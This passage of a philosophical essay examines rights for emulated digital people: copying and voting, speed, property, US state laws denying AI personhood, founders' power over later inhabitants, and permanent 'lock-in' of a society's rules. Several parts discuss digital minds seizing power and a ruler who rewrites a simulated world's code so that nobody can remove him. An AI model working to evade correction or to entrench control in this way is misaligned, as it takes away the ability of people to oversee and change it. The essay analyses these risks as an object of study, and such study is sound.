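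### Privacy, speed and unauthorised copies

Freedom of thought is one of the few human rights that usually have no exceptions, because merely thinking something doesn't hurt anyone. But Bostrom and Shulman suggest that a sufficiently powerful AI could commit "mind crime" by creating conscious beings inside its own mind and abusing them, and that regulators may therefore need to monitor some private thoughts. This is no reason to read a digital villager's mind, because she is no more likely than a novelist to create a conscious person by imagining one.

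Someone will have to inspect the computers, though, to find abuse that outsiders can't see. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a digital inspector who sees everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. Anybody could examine the inspector's code beforehand. Such an inspection would reveal very little about innocent people, but their privacy would still depend on who writes the criminal law, because a government could make disloyalty a crime and send in the same inspector.

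Sandberg also asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time, so that it can take part in non-digital society. To a villager running at a thousandth of normal speed, a half-hour phone call would seem to last less than two seconds. Guaranteeing normal speed to anyone who wants it would prevent this, and a village could still run slowly if it preferred.

Running too fast can also be harmful. A defendant running at 260 times normal speed would experience a six-month wait for trial as 130 years. A ten-year prison sentence would last 2,600 years for her but less than four days for somebody running at a thousandth of normal speed. Laws about trials, sentences and terms of office would have to specify whose time is used to measure them.

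Speed affects freedom of speech too, because a fast campaigner could write 260 speeches while her opponent wrote one. Bostrom and Shulman say that rights to speech and reproduction need adapting for AIs with superhuman abilities in those areas, and compare this to limits on what billionaires may spend on elections.

The right not to be copied without consent would protect against perhaps the worst harm on the list. Bostrom and Shulman say that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. Biological people would need protection too. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could ban attempts to simulate any living person without their consent. They warn that a blackmailer might threaten to hurt a simulation of his victim, or of someone the victim loved. The victim might pay even if unsure whether the simulation could feel anything.

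Their ban would not protect the dead. The villagers might want to rebuild a grandmother who died before anyone could ask her, and Bostrom and Shulman mention more or less accurate replicas as one way the dead might arguably benefit. People could say in their wills whether they want to be copied. If somebody made a forbidden copy, a court could not put things right by deleting her, because she would be a person who had done nothing wrong.

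### Free copying, equal votes and a guaranteed income

Gizmodo's list includes a right to copy oneself. Suppose the village grants this right and gives each person one vote and a guaranteed $3,000 a year, enough to cover the hardware and a little more. The village has 1,000 people and a fixed investment income of $30 million a year, so the guarantee costs only a tenth of that.

The harness-maker wants to change the village's religion. He copies himself, and every month he and all his copies each make another copy. He needs no savings, because the guaranteed income pays for their hardware.

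After ten months there are 1,024 of him and 999 other villagers, so he can win any vote. The guaranteed income costs about $27.6 million a year after thirteen months and $52.1 million after fourteen, which is more than the village can pay.

Copying undermines voting and the guaranteed income separately. A rich harness-maker could still win a majority by paying for copies of himself if the village abolished the guaranteed income, and copying would still bankrupt the guarantee if nobody could vote. Biological populations can also outgrow their budgets or change an electorate, but this usually takes generations, and children often disagree with their parents.

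Bostrom and Shulman acknowledge both problems. They say that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any chosen cause, society must either regulate the creation of such minds or modify the rule of one person, one vote. They also think a universal income would soon require limits on reproduction. The table compares solutions they propose with some others.

| Repair | Effect on the vote | Effect on the income | Main drawback |
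|---|---|---|---|
| Limit how often anyone can copy themselves | Prevents sudden takeovers | Slows the growth in cost | Restricts reproduction |
| Require a $60,000 fund for each copy | Makes a majority cost about $60 million | The fund pays the $3,000 | The rich can still buy power |
| Divide one vote among all copies of a person | Prevents a takeover | None | Copies who have grown apart still share a vote |
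| Make copies wait 18 calendar years to vote | Delays a takeover | None | Copies live under laws they had no part in making |
| Limit the political power of illegal copies | Removes a motive for making them | Little | Penalises copies for their creator's crime |

Requiring funds for new copies extends Karnofsky's rule that new copies must have long contracts. Dividing one vote among copies extends Bostrom and Shulman's suggestion that related copies might share some rights and responsibilities, for example over inventions or a reputation. They argue that we already hold a man responsible for what he did thirty years ago, and that two recent copies could be more alike than he and his younger self. But a copy who had married, moved away and changed her politics would have good reason to object to having only a thousandth of a vote.

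Bostrom and Shulman propose limiting the power of illegal copies, although they also hold that two beings with the same functioning and experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. They consider these views compatible because beings of equal status can sometimes deserve different treatment for practical reasons. The policy is still hard on copies, who didn't choose to be created, and a fairer version would give them a full vote after a fixed time.

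A limit on copying combined with required funds would protect the vote and the income reasonably well, and it would take away something people can manage without. A generous limit would let most people have children, but it would have to stay in place because digital people need not die. If every adult could make one new person every 25 calendar years, the population could double in that time. Without the funds, the village's income would have to grow by about 2.8% a year forever to keep up with the population.

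### Property, contracts and the power to sue

A villager with all these rights would still need a way to enforce them. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue there is a case for letting digital people hold property, make contracts and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm done to them. Property rights would let the villager keep her bank account. A contract would bind the operator who promised to run her for sixty years, and a tort claim would let her recover damages from someone who copied or hurt her.

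Proponents of rights for digital people, such as the rights to earn money, own property and sue, argue that these rights could prevent enormous injustices. They argue that the rights could also make digital minds less likely to seize power, because minds that have them have less need for violence or deception. They note that by default digital people will have no legally protected rights.

They also warn that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more power that everyone recognises as legitimate. The village example shows how votes could do this. Property rights could have a similar effect if fast, numerous minds earned and saved more than anyone else. The right to sue a torturer carries much less risk, because it protects people without giving them much control over others. It therefore seems sensible to grant protection from torture and unauthorised copying early,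 and to be more careful about votes and unlimited property.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest rules for designing digital minds. These might require that a sentient digital mind be able to express its interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that it wants to leave its circumstances. They think such rules should not have to wait for agreement about which systems are conscious.

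Rights modelled on human ones may miss the most important decision about minds that people design from scratch, which is what those minds will need. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that Bostrom and Shulman's list is too close to a declaration of human rights. Its example is an AI that a campaign trains to post political messages and that carries on after the election. Being silenced might feel to this AI the way being unable to breathe feels to a human. A right to free speech doesn't solve the problem, which is that somebody created a mind with a desperate need to do something nobody wants done. A reply, apparently by Bostrom or Shulman, calls the list the wreckage of an abandoned book and says that reasoning from first principles might be just as prone to error as reasoning by analogy.

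The criticism is weak when applied to an emulated villager, because she has the same needs as the human she came from. But for a designed mind, it is a good reason to regulate which desires designers may give it before deciding what it may say.

### The law in late 2026

Several American states have passed laws that could deny digital people every right on the list. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 to deny AI legal personhood, declare that it is not conscious or make related provisions. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have each passed such a bill.

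Tennessee's law would most clearly apply to an emulated human. Since April 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code has excluded artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and any type of machine. The original bill, the Tennessee General Assembly's *Senate Bill 837* (2025), explicitly kept corporations as persons. Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) gives the sponsors' reasons, which include AI systems running for office and robots as chief executives. The sponsors did not have emulated humans in mind, but if a Tennessee farmer had his brain destructively scanned today, his land would presumably pass to his heirs, and his emulation could not own it despite remembering buying it.

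Idaho's 2022 law and Utah's 2024 law would probably apply to him too. Idaho forbids personhood for artificial intelligence, inanimate objects, nonhuman animals and environmental elements (Liebman 2026, *Legislating Nonpersonhood*). The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood for eleven kinds of thing, including AI, inanimate objects and the weather. The Utah bill's sponsor told a committee that it identified personhood with "a human being, and that's it". A lawyer could argue that a copied human mind is not artificial intelligence, but a court might still treat the computer running it as an inanimate object.

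The count includes North Dakota, but according to Liebman, legislators there removed the ban before passing the bill, so the 2023 law only defines "person" for interpreting statutes.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which was pending in June 2026, would go much further. As introduced, it covers any software that can simulate humanlike cognition and produce outputs by computation, including emulations. It would declare all such systems nonsentient, bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company, and assign their assets to whoever is responsible for developing, deploying or operating them. So the villager's savings could belong to her operator. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed its own bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

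The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises these laws and bills for having no expiry date or scheduled scientific review. It suggests that Oklahoma's could have lapsed after ten years unless legislators renewed it. This seems a modest proposal, because the ban would still apply to today's chatbots, and legislators would have to reconsider it before it applied to digital people nobody had considered. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court, and the case was still pending in June.

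In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons". The aim was to make them responsible for damage they caused, not to protect them. The Commission did not take up the idea.

A digital villager might try to hold her savings through a company, since these states still recognise companies as persons. But somebody with legal standing would have to run it, and she would depend on that person's honesty.

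Laws on digital copies of real people mostly concern how those people look and sound. In Tennessee, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick, people can sue anyone who knowingly makes their voice or likeness available to the public without permission. They can also sue over tools whose main purpose is to imitate their voice or likeness. Neither rule would cover a clinic that secretly ran a copy of a man's brain on a private computer, because the clinic would not be making anything public and its scanner's main purpose would not be to imitate his voice. If the clinic sold videos of the copy, the man could sue over the use of his face, but the copy could not sue at all because it would not be a person under Tennessee law.

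## May founders fix how later inhabitants live?

Parents decide a great deal for their children, including which language and religion they learn first. A founder could go much further and decide what later inhabitants may know, where they may go and perhaps even what they can want.

### The right to an open future

The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that every child has a right to an open future. A small child can't yet exercise some rights, such as the right to choose a religion or a trade, but other people can violate them in advance. In Feinberg's example, a two-month-old baby can't walk down the street, but somebody who cut off her legs would already be violating her right to do so. Parents therefore hold such rights in trust for the adult the child will become.

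Amish schooling is the best-known test of this idea. Wisconsin required children to attend school until they were 16. Three fathers from Amish communities stopped sending theirs after the eighth grade, at 14 or 15, because they thought high school encouraged competition and worldly success and would draw the children away from the faith. A court fined them $5 each. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled for the fathers. It held that another year or two of school would do little for the children but might threaten the community. The court also reasoned that anyone who later left would find work, because employers value the habits that Amish children learn.

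Justice William Douglas dissented in part. Buss explains in *What Does Frieda Yoder Believe?* that Douglas challenged the Court's focus on parents' rights, since an Amish child might want to go to high school. Only Frieda Yoder had testified that she agreed with her father. Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, sees the case as showing what happens to a 15-year-old who has no right to decide on her own education. Asking the children would have been better than not asking, but it would not have settled much, because a girl who wanted to stay at school would have had to contradict her father in court and then go home with him.

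Feinberg wanted parents to send children into adult life with as many opportunities as possible, but no upbringing keeps everything open. A girl who spends her childhood practising the violin gives up other things she might have been good at. A modern school opens many more careers than an Amish childhood does, but it also closes off a way of life, because somebody who joins a small church at thirty can't have the life of somebody who has always belonged to it. Ebels-Duggan, in *Featured Philosop-her*, adds that the Amish want their children to live by values they endorse, and by their own standards have failed as parents if the children don't.

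A more modest version of the right seems defensible. A child should grow up able to read, aware that people live in other ways, and with a skill that outsiders would pay for and somewhere to go. An Amish teenager in Wisconsin roughly meets this standard, though two more years of school might have made leaving easier. But she meets it largely because she lives near a town, and the valley has none nearby unless somebody provides one.

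### Children on a ship that cannot turn back

The philosopher Neil Levy describes much tighter limits in *Would it be immoral to send out a generation starship?* (2016). A generation ship travels so slowly that several generations live and die aboard before it arrives. It can work only if most of the children become its next crew. A girl might be able to choose between cooking, gardening and engineering, but she can't become a cook once enough others have trained as cooks. She also can't withdraw into a religious community or decide to work part-time.

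A small population would limit her choices even if nobody gave her orders. On a ship of 1,000 people who each live for 80 years, about 12 or 13 children reach adulthood each year. If the ship needs 20 doctors who each work for 40 years, it needs a new doctor every two years, so only one young person in 25 can become a doctor, however many would be good at it. The same kind of limit would apply to blacksmiths in a sealed village of 1,000.

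*Worldship Ethics* (Schwartz, 2018) argues that worldship voyages could easily exploit the people born aboard. To avoid this, it argues, nobody should launch a ship that would deny them certain freedoms, including freedom of education, choice of work, and control over whether they have children.

Education is the easiest of these to provide, because a library weighs very little. Freedom of work requires more people or machines than the ship strictly needs, so that an engineer can give up engineering without endangering lives. Control over reproduction depends largely on the size of the population. Suppose women have two children each on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2. By chance alone, the number of births in a generation will typically be about 12% above or below the average with 25 mothers, but within 1% of it with 10,000. A large ship could therefore let couples decide how many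 children to have and adjust slowly if the population drifted, while a crew of 98 would need its marriage rules.

The founders of the simulated valley could grant all these freedoms more easily than a ship's designers could. They could expand the valley by adding computers, and an inhabitant could leave by having her saved state sent elsewhere. If they closed the valley, they would be choosing to confine its children, whereas a ship's designers could at least say that physics left them little choice.

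Umbrello and Balistreri, in *Human Enhancement and Reproductive Ethics on Generation Ships*, set a stricter condition, that the crew should have children only if they can give them a good life as well as food and medicine. Umbrello and Balistreri reject the view of some philosophers that having a child is permissible as long as the child's life will be worth living. Nobody can say exactly where that threshold lies, and the slightest misfortune could push a life at the threshold below it. Adults may accept hardship for the sake of a mission, but they can't accept it on behalf of their children. If the crew can't give children a good life, they should have none, which would end the mission.

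A "good life" is no easier to define than a life worth living, but the higher standard leaves more room for error. Parents who slightly overestimate what they can provide will have a child with a mediocre life if they were aiming for a good one, but may have a child who would be better off not existing if they were aiming for a life barely worth living.

Umbrello and Balistreri think genetic enhancement could help, for example by making children more resistant to radiation. They also mention enhancements that might make the children more empathetic and more grateful to their parents. Resistance to radiation benefits a child whatever she thinks of the voyage, but engineered gratitude would mainly benefit her parents, because it would make her less likely to complain.

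### Does it matter that they would not otherwise exist?

Founders have a reply to all this, which Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) as the non-identity problem.

1. If the founders had stayed at home, different couples would have met and conceived at different times. The children of the ship or the valley would never have existed.
2. To harm somebody is to make her worse off than she would otherwise have been.
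3. A child whose life is worth living is not worse off than if she had never existed.
4. So founding the settlement did not harm her.
5. If it harmed nobody, it wronged nobody.

Parfit thought that if we can create either of two groups of equal size, it is worse to create the group with worse lives, even though nobody in it could have had a better life. On that view, a founder who could build a valley with a way out should not build one without it.

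In 1982 the philosopher Gregory Kavka described a couple who had planned to have no children. A rich man offers them $50,000 to produce a child who will be his slave, and they agree so that they can buy a yacht. The child's life is worth living, and he would not exist without the bargain, but few people would deny that his parents wronged him. It seems possible to wrong somebody without making him worse off, perhaps by creating him in circumstances where others will certainly violate his rights.

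*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2024) is about mistreating digital minds while making them safe. It considers the same defence from a company that says its emulation would otherwise not exist, and gives three answers. First, the emulation's life may not be good overall, because constant deception deprives her of knowledge and real relationships. Second, even a good life overall wouldn't justify every harm in it, just as a burglar who steals your philosophy books wrongs you even if he leaves enough money to replace them. Third, some copies exist only long enough for the company to frighten them in a test, so they never receive the benefits that were supposed to make up for the harm.

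A further problem for founders is that the defence covers their decision to create the children but not what anyone does afterwards. Suppose the founder orders that no school may mention the world outside. The order might affect who is born by changing who courts whom. But a teacher who obeys it withholds the lesson from a particular girl who would be better off with it. The teacher can't reply that the girl would not otherwise exist, because the girl already exists.

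Instead of relying on teachers, the founder could build the rule into the valley's software so that nobody could break it. His excuse would then be stronger, since no later decision would be keeping the girl ignorant. But making a rule impossible to change surely doesn't make it easier to justify. Founders can reasonably appeal to non-identity for limits they couldn't avoid, such as the speed of the ship, but not for limits they could have let others remove.

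### Children designed to love the valley

A founder might try to remove the conflict by designing children who love the valley. A daughter designed this way gets up before dawn to feed the horses and has never wanted to be anywhere else.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has argued that creating people who enjoy serving others need not wrong them. Nobody chooses their first desires, which come from genes and upbringing, and a woman's love of music is still her own even if she inherited it from her mother. A person designed to enjoy serving would get what she wants more often than most people do. She also could not have started with different desires, because a mind designed with different desires would have been somebody else.

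Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to some designs of this kind. In a 2020 paper they discuss a conscious probe that engineers create to fly into the Sun, collect data and die happily. The probe gets what it wants, but it gives up a life as valuable as a human's for the convenience of its makers. They propose that any artificial being that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect, meaning a proper appreciation of its own worth, and should be free to explore values other than those its designers gave it.

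If the engineers made refusal unthinkable for the probe, its enthusiasm is very weak evidence that the mission is good for it. A critic could reply that the probe values knowledge more than survival, as some human explorers have, but those explorers knew what else life offered and could have refused to go.

A daughter who loves ploughing can still value herself, so she meets the demand for self-respect. A daughter who would happily let the operator delete her to save electricity does not. Freedom to explore other values is a stricter requirement for a founder who wants to preserve a way of life. He could give the daughter a strong love of horses, but she would have to be able to read about the sea and come to love it more. A founder who goes no further does little more than an ordinary parent with a strong enthusiasm.

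Philosophers have debated a similar question about biological children. *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006) reports no consensus on whether cloning a child, or selecting her genes for a trait her parents want, could threaten her autonomy. A founder who designed a mind in software would have more control than these parents, because a child with selected genes still has an ordinary human brain and may refuse to become the athlete her parents wanted.

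Bradley and Saad's main example is an emulation called Emma, whom a fictional company builds from the scans of thousands of volunteers. The company's engineers train her to associate unwanted thoughts with stress and fear until she stops having those thoughts. They also delete her belief that humans should not dominate machines. She holds her new values deeply and feels that they are her own, but the engineers have made her averse to examining them. She might well work without pay and say how much she enjoys it.

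Bradley and Saad consider whether the engineers could solve the problem by making Emma consent. They answer that her consent comes too late, because it results from the process it is supposed to justify. It is also uninformed, because the company has to deceive her to test her. They also think the evidence for consent should be especially strong when other people get most of the benefit, as when somebody offers a kidney to a stranger.

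The company removed Emma's objections, but the designed daughter never had any, so the charge of brainwashing is much weaker in the daughter's case. The charge of exploitation could apply to both, because someone who profits from their work has shaped what they think of it and controls everything around them.

The founder would also probably not design her correctly on the first attempt. He might create dozens of daughters who were bored by horses before he got one who loved them. Each would be a person, and he would have to give her a life outside his plan or delete her. Even someone who accepts Petersen's argument about the final daughter should object to deleting the others.

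### How one generation could decide for all the rest

Parents and founders usually have limited control over the distant future because they die and their grandchildren change things. Digital founders may not have this limit. Writers call a feature of society locked in if, for a very long time, people cannot change it or have only a very small chance of doing so. Definitions vary, according to *What is lock-in*. One definition requires only that a feature will very probably last a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's definition requires a single decision-maker at the highest level of the world, with values that never change. Under the first definition, one remote valley could be locked in while the rest of the universe changed freely.

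In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky lists things that have stopped past rulers from keeping their societies the same forever. The table applies his list to the valley.

| What has kept societies changing | How a digital founder could remove it |
|---|---|
| Rulers grow old and die | The founder doesn't age, and a saved copy can replace him |
| New generations replace old ones | Nobody dies, so there is little room for births |
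| Governments can't watch everyone | Copies of the founder monitor every household |
| Droughts, plagues and shortages upset plans | Software controls the weather, and the inhabitants need few resources |
| People look for improvements | After enough progress, there may be little left to improve |
| Other societies attack or compete | Distance, treaties or strong defences keep them away |

Ending ageing could by itself make a community's customs last much longer. A community with a new generation every 25 years hands on its customs 40 times in a thousand years. If 95% of the customs survived each time, only about 13% would survive all 40. If the founding generation were still alive and in charge, it would not need to hand them on.

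Cold Takes gives an example of how a ruler could use these powers. A community of digital people forms its own government, which turns authoritarian and abolishes their basic rights. The ruler then gets access to their world's source code and rewrites it so that nobody can ever remove him from power. If someone is about to remove him, the software blocks the action or returns the world to an earlier state.

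Outsiders could still destroy or reprogram the ruler's computers, unless the computers were light-years from anyone who cared. If the nearest outsiders were 100 light-years away, news of a massacre would take 100 years to reach them, and their response would take at least another 100 years to arrive. An inhabitant running at 260 times normal speed would live through at least 52,000 years before it arrived.

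Rules also have to survive accidental damage. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that advanced AI would let people preserve detailed statements of many different values perfectly, and build institutions that would very probably pursue those values competently for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

Digital storage can last this long because a machine can use the other copies to fix errors in one. Suppose a rule is a yes or no, and each copy has a 1% chance per year of flipping. Once a year, the machine compares all the copies and resets any that disagree with the majority.

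| Copies | Chance per year that most are wrong | Average time until failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 100 years |
| 3 | About 1 in 3,400 | 3,400 years |
| 5 | About 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years |
| 11 | About 1 in 2.3 billion | 2.3 billion years |

These figures depend on the copies failing independently, so the founder would have to keep them far enough apart that no single fire or traitor could reach most of them.

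Even if a founder's rules never change, someone has to interpret them in new situations. It might be unclear whether a ban on engines written in 2100 also forbids a villager to breed a horse ten times as strong as any now alive. The founder could save a mind that understood his intentions, wake a fresh copy for each hard case and return it to storage afterward. Because each copy would start from the same state, its values would have little time to drift. But someone would first have to explain the last 900,000 years to it, and whoever did that would have a lot of influence over its answer.

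### Would lock-in cost too much?

In *Will Tech Help Totalitarians?*, Hanson (2021) accuses Karnofsky of ignoring costs. Karnofsky's ruler can reset his world freely only because its inhabitants do no useful work. In the economy that Hanson expects, emulations design the computers, supply the power and write the code. Replacing them with copies from generations earlier would leave the ruler with workers who didn't know how to use the current machines. Spies and censorship are also expensive, and a society that pays for all this will lose out to rivals that don't.

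Hanson also doubts that reading minds would help tyrants as much as people fear. Those who control the hardware could probably read surface thoughts, but he thinks this adds little to hearing everything people say and controlling their schools and news. Rebels could talk indirectly, and some of the people watching them would be lazy, corrupt or secretly on their side.

Even a small disadvantage adds up if it slows growth. If the ruler's economy grew by 2% a year and an equally rich neighbour's grew by 3%, the neighbour would be about 130 times as rich after 500 years. But the neighbour might have no interest in conquering him. Hanson himself accepts that lock-in is a real danger in two situations that worry him: a world government with no outside rivals, and defence so much cheaper than attack that a local government can ignore its neighbours.

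Hanson's objection is strong against the idea that most of civilisation will end up in worlds that reset, but much weaker against the possibility that a few such worlds will exist. He points out that no billionaire he knows of pays people to live out a fantasy on his island, even on a tiny scale. The valley might be a rare exception, but its rarity would do little to help its inhabitants. Cheaper kinds of lock-in would also avoid much of his objection. Replying to Hanson, Karnofsky suggested, for example, that a ruler could reset people's minds but keep the results of their research.

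Karnofsky later conceded that his discussion of lock-in was thin, and that technology seems less likely to remove competition than any other source of change. But he gave several reasons why competition might end. Whoever first used AI to automate research could gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months. The major powers might also divide the galaxy by treaty, or find settlements easier to defend than to attack.

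If competition continued, later generations might still not be free. Karnofsky thinks it might fill the galaxy with the most ambitious, aggressive and hard-working beings, who would do little except gather resources. No founder would have imposed this way of life, but the inhabitants could not change it. He contrasts this outcome with a future that stays open and unpredictable, which people might have to protect deliberately.

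He also argues that lock-in becomes more likely over time, because an open society can close at any moment and may then never reopen. If an open community had a 1% chance each century of being locked in, it would have about an even chance of still being open after 6,900 years and almost none after 100,000. People who want the valley to stay open therefore can't rely on leaving its rules alone.

### A congregation in the year 3000

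Lock-in might happen even without a tyrant or a simulated world. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described how a religious community on Earth might use AI to keep its beliefs for a thousand years. He assumes that the world avoids several disasters, with AI staying under human control, power remaining spread among many people, everyone having enough income to live on, and governments neither forcing people to encounter other views nor letting them shut out everything.

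In this scenario, AI makes the outside world more frightening by producing extremely addictive entertainment, quickly inventing new social movements and studying each person closely enough to manipulate them. Parents would have good reason to protect their children from these influences.

AI also makes it easy to shield children from outside ideas. Parents who reject mainstream culture now have to check every book and often settle for worse ones. An AI could write ten thousand exciting novels that fit their beliefs. It could also teach advanced calculus without mentioning evolution, and check all of a child's messages for signs of doubt. Children from closed communities now often earn less as adults because of their isolation, but nobody in this future needs a job. If medicine ends ageing, the elders who set the rules in 2025 may still be in charge in 3025.

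Shlegeris imagines a pastor who asks an AI what it will do to his congregation's faith. The AI says it depends on how they use it, and recommends filters, lessons and monitoring. Some of the congregation follow the advice and remain believers. In the year 3000 their homeschooling group still meets every Wednesday and teaches that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

Many people Shlegeris knows think that anyone with enough time and intelligence would want to reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which their beliefs and principles fit together after they have considered the arguments. They expect that believers in a young Earth, for example, would look at the geological evidence and change their minds. Shlegeris replies that his friends assume everybody else values truth as much as they do. He expects that most people who had to choose between a belief central to their identity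 and the principle of believing whatever a wiser version of themselves would believe would keep the belief, and would switch to a different AI if theirs told them that their faith was unfounded.

Shlegeris admits that he isn't confident, and his argument depends mostly on his impression of other people. The Amish give the argument some support. By most estimates, more than four in five of their young people choose baptism, although they can see how other people live. But the beliefs of faithful people also change when nobody filters what they hear. Many Christians once used scripture to defend slavery, and very few do now. Stubbornness alone would not be enough for a congregation to keep every belief for a thousand years.

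Much therefore depends on who controls the filter. A woman who asks an AI to protect her faith has made a choice about her own life, much as a former drinker might ask friends to keep alcohol away from her. She should be able to cancel the arrangement, but only after a delay, in case she asks to cancel in a moment of weakness. Her son did not choose the filter, and if the AI removes each of his doubts as it appears, he may never be able to ask for anything else. Under the modest right to an open future, his parents could teach him that the Earth is young, but he would have to learn before adulthood that most people disagree and why. It is harder to say whether outsiders should enforce this, since they would need some power over the community.

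### What should stay open to change?

Founders could also use these methods to protect rights, as Karnofsky hopes, but the choice of method matters even when the aim is good. Suppose the valley automatically resets by ten years whenever someone abolishes free elections. The reset is meant to protect the rights of residents, including a nine-year-old girl, but it would delete her because she did not exist in the saved state. It would be much better if the software blocked the order to abolish elections or alerted people outside who could help.

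Founders may also be wrong about which rights to protect. In early 1861 the US Congress approved a constitutional amendment that would have prevented any later amendment from letting Congress abolish slavery in the states. A few states ratified it, but the Civil War made it irrelevant. West Germany's 1949 constitution also made some protections unamendable, including those for human dignity and the basic principles of democracy. Both sets of drafters thought they were protecting something important, so founders' sincerity is not enough to justify making a rule permanent.

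The best candidates for permanent protection are rights that let inhabitants change everything else. They include the right to leave, the right to know one's situation, and the right not to be edited or reset without consent. If these rights were secure, villagers who keep horses could continue for ten thousand years or stop within a year. A founder who cared about horses could still teach people to love them, though he might be disappointed that he couldn't require people to keep them.

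Even these rights would need some room for revision. The founders might leave somebody out, as many early declarations of rights left out women, so later inhabitants must be able to extend the protection to more people. But a rule that allowed additions and forbade removals would also be unsafe, because somebody could add a right for the founder's saved copy to own all the computers, and the right to leave would then be worth very little.

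Rules about the way of life itself could expire unless the inhabitants renewed them. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that about half the adults alive at any time would be dead within 19 years, and concluded that every law should lapse after 19 years.

Jefferson's calculation fails if nobody dies, because the people who made a rule could keep renewing it forever. In a village of 900 founders and 100 people born later, the founders would win every vote. The village could also require a majority among those who had arrived or grown up since the founding. Those 100 people could then refuse to renew a ban on tractors, though they would still need founders' votes to pass a new rule.

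## Can many separate communities share one future, and who protects the people inside them?

The villagers who want tractors and those who don't could live apart instead of trying to outvote each other. Robert Nozick defends this kind of solution in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He doubts that any one society would be best for everyone, so he describes a framework in which people can found, join and leave many different societies.

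### Nozick's imagined worlds

Nozick begins by supposing that you can create any world, complete with inhabitants, by imagining it. The inhabitants have the same power, so each of them can stay with you or imagine another world and move there. A world is stable if none of its inhabitants can imagine another stable world where they would rather live. Nozick counts a stable world as a utopia for the people in it.

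If you imagine a world in which you are king and everyone else ploughs your fields, your subjects will imagine the same world without you and move there. Nozick concludes that nobody in a stable world can take more from the others than their presence adds, so the freedom to leave would prevent exploitation without any laws against it.

Nozick has to forbid imagining people who want only to plough for you, because none of them would want to leave and your kingdom would be stable. Bader, in *The framework for utopia*, suggests that the model could avoid this problem by filling each world with people at random.

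The model produces many utopias because people want different things. Bader points out that variety isn't the goal, since a single community would be enough if everybody wanted the same life.

### Real communities under a minimal state

People can't create worlds by imagining them, so Nozick replaces the imagined worlds with communities that people found and join voluntarily. A community may be as strict as its members like. A minimal state oversees all the communities, but only to protect people from force, theft and fraud and to enforce contracts. People who want to conquer their neighbours may live together by their own principles, but the state stops them from trying.

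Nozick thinks we know far too little to design the best society, and compares people who try to cavemen planning how everyone should live for all time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes his framework as a discovery procedure, since people learn which communities suit them by trying several. It reports that his favourite example was the kibbutzim, Israeli communes that shared property and work. About 6% of Israeli adults lived in one in the 1970s, although almost anyone could have joined. Nozick took this as a sign of how few people would choose socialism, but under his framework those few can live as they want without having to persuade everyone else.

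Bader finds several gaps between the imagined worlds and the real communities. In the model, nothing stops people from leaving, so anyone who stays must prefer to. A real villager may stay because she can't afford to move. Ten households might all prefer a new village, but stay because each would go only if the other nine did. Others may stay because they wrongly believe the new village would fail. In all these cases the community is stable, but it isn't a utopia. Bader therefore argues that a state that did more than Nozick allows, such as by paying for moves, might come closer to utopia than a minimal one.

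He also shows that the argument rules out little, because its only test is whether the people now living in a community want to stay. A founder could pass that test by killing or brainwashing everyone who was unhappy. Nozick's theory of rights forbids this, but he wanted his argument about utopia to work for readers who reject that theory.

The right to leave is less secure than it seems. Suppose a village of 400 would close without its only blacksmith, and he wants to go. Forcing him to stay gives the other 399 people the community they want and disappoints only him. If the aim is to put as many people as possible in their favourite community, the state should make him stay. Anyone who thinks he should be free to leave needs a reason other than satisfying as many people as possible. Contracts raise a related problem. Nozick's theory of rights may require a man who promised to stay for ten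 years to keep his promise, but Nozick's argument about utopia implies that he should be free to go as soon as he changes his mind.

### Do simulated worlds come closer to the model?

Land is the most obvious thing that is scarce for Nozick's communities but not in his imagined worlds. When a farming village splits, one side keeps the good fields. If the village is simulated, both sides can keep them, because an operator can copy the landscape and the villagers need roughly the same amount of computing wherever they live.

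Moving would also be easier. If a digital person takes up a thousand terabytes, a 100-gigabit-per-second link could send her to another operator in about 22 hours. She could first have a copy live in the new valley for a year and report back. The ten hesitant households could each sign a promise to go if the other nine did, with software set to move them only once all ten had signed.

Simulated worlds would still fall short of the model. A woman with no savings can't leave if her new home charges $2,000 a year for hardware. Her husband and mother may not want to come. She could leave a copy with them, but the copy who went would still lose them. The operator of her current world may refuse to export her, or store her in a format that nobody else's computers can run.

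A new world may also resemble existing ones more than its founder hoped. Grimmelmann (2025) argues in *Cyber-Libertarian Exit* that online communities above a moderate size all tend to develop a bureaucracy for moderating posts, much as many kinds of animal have evolved the shape of a crab. If virtual villages do the same, someone who leaves one to escape its officials may find officials in the next.

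The most serious difference is that a founder who designed his own inhabitants could make them never want to leave, which Nozick forbids. The stability of their community would then be no evidence about whether life there was good.

### An archipelago with a central government

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines a wizard who reveals a chain of unknown islands and gives a free ship to any group big enough to start a colony. Conservative Christians settle one island and strict libertarians another. People trying to lose weight found a community where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts at work. A central government, UniGov, has more duties than Nozick's minimal state:

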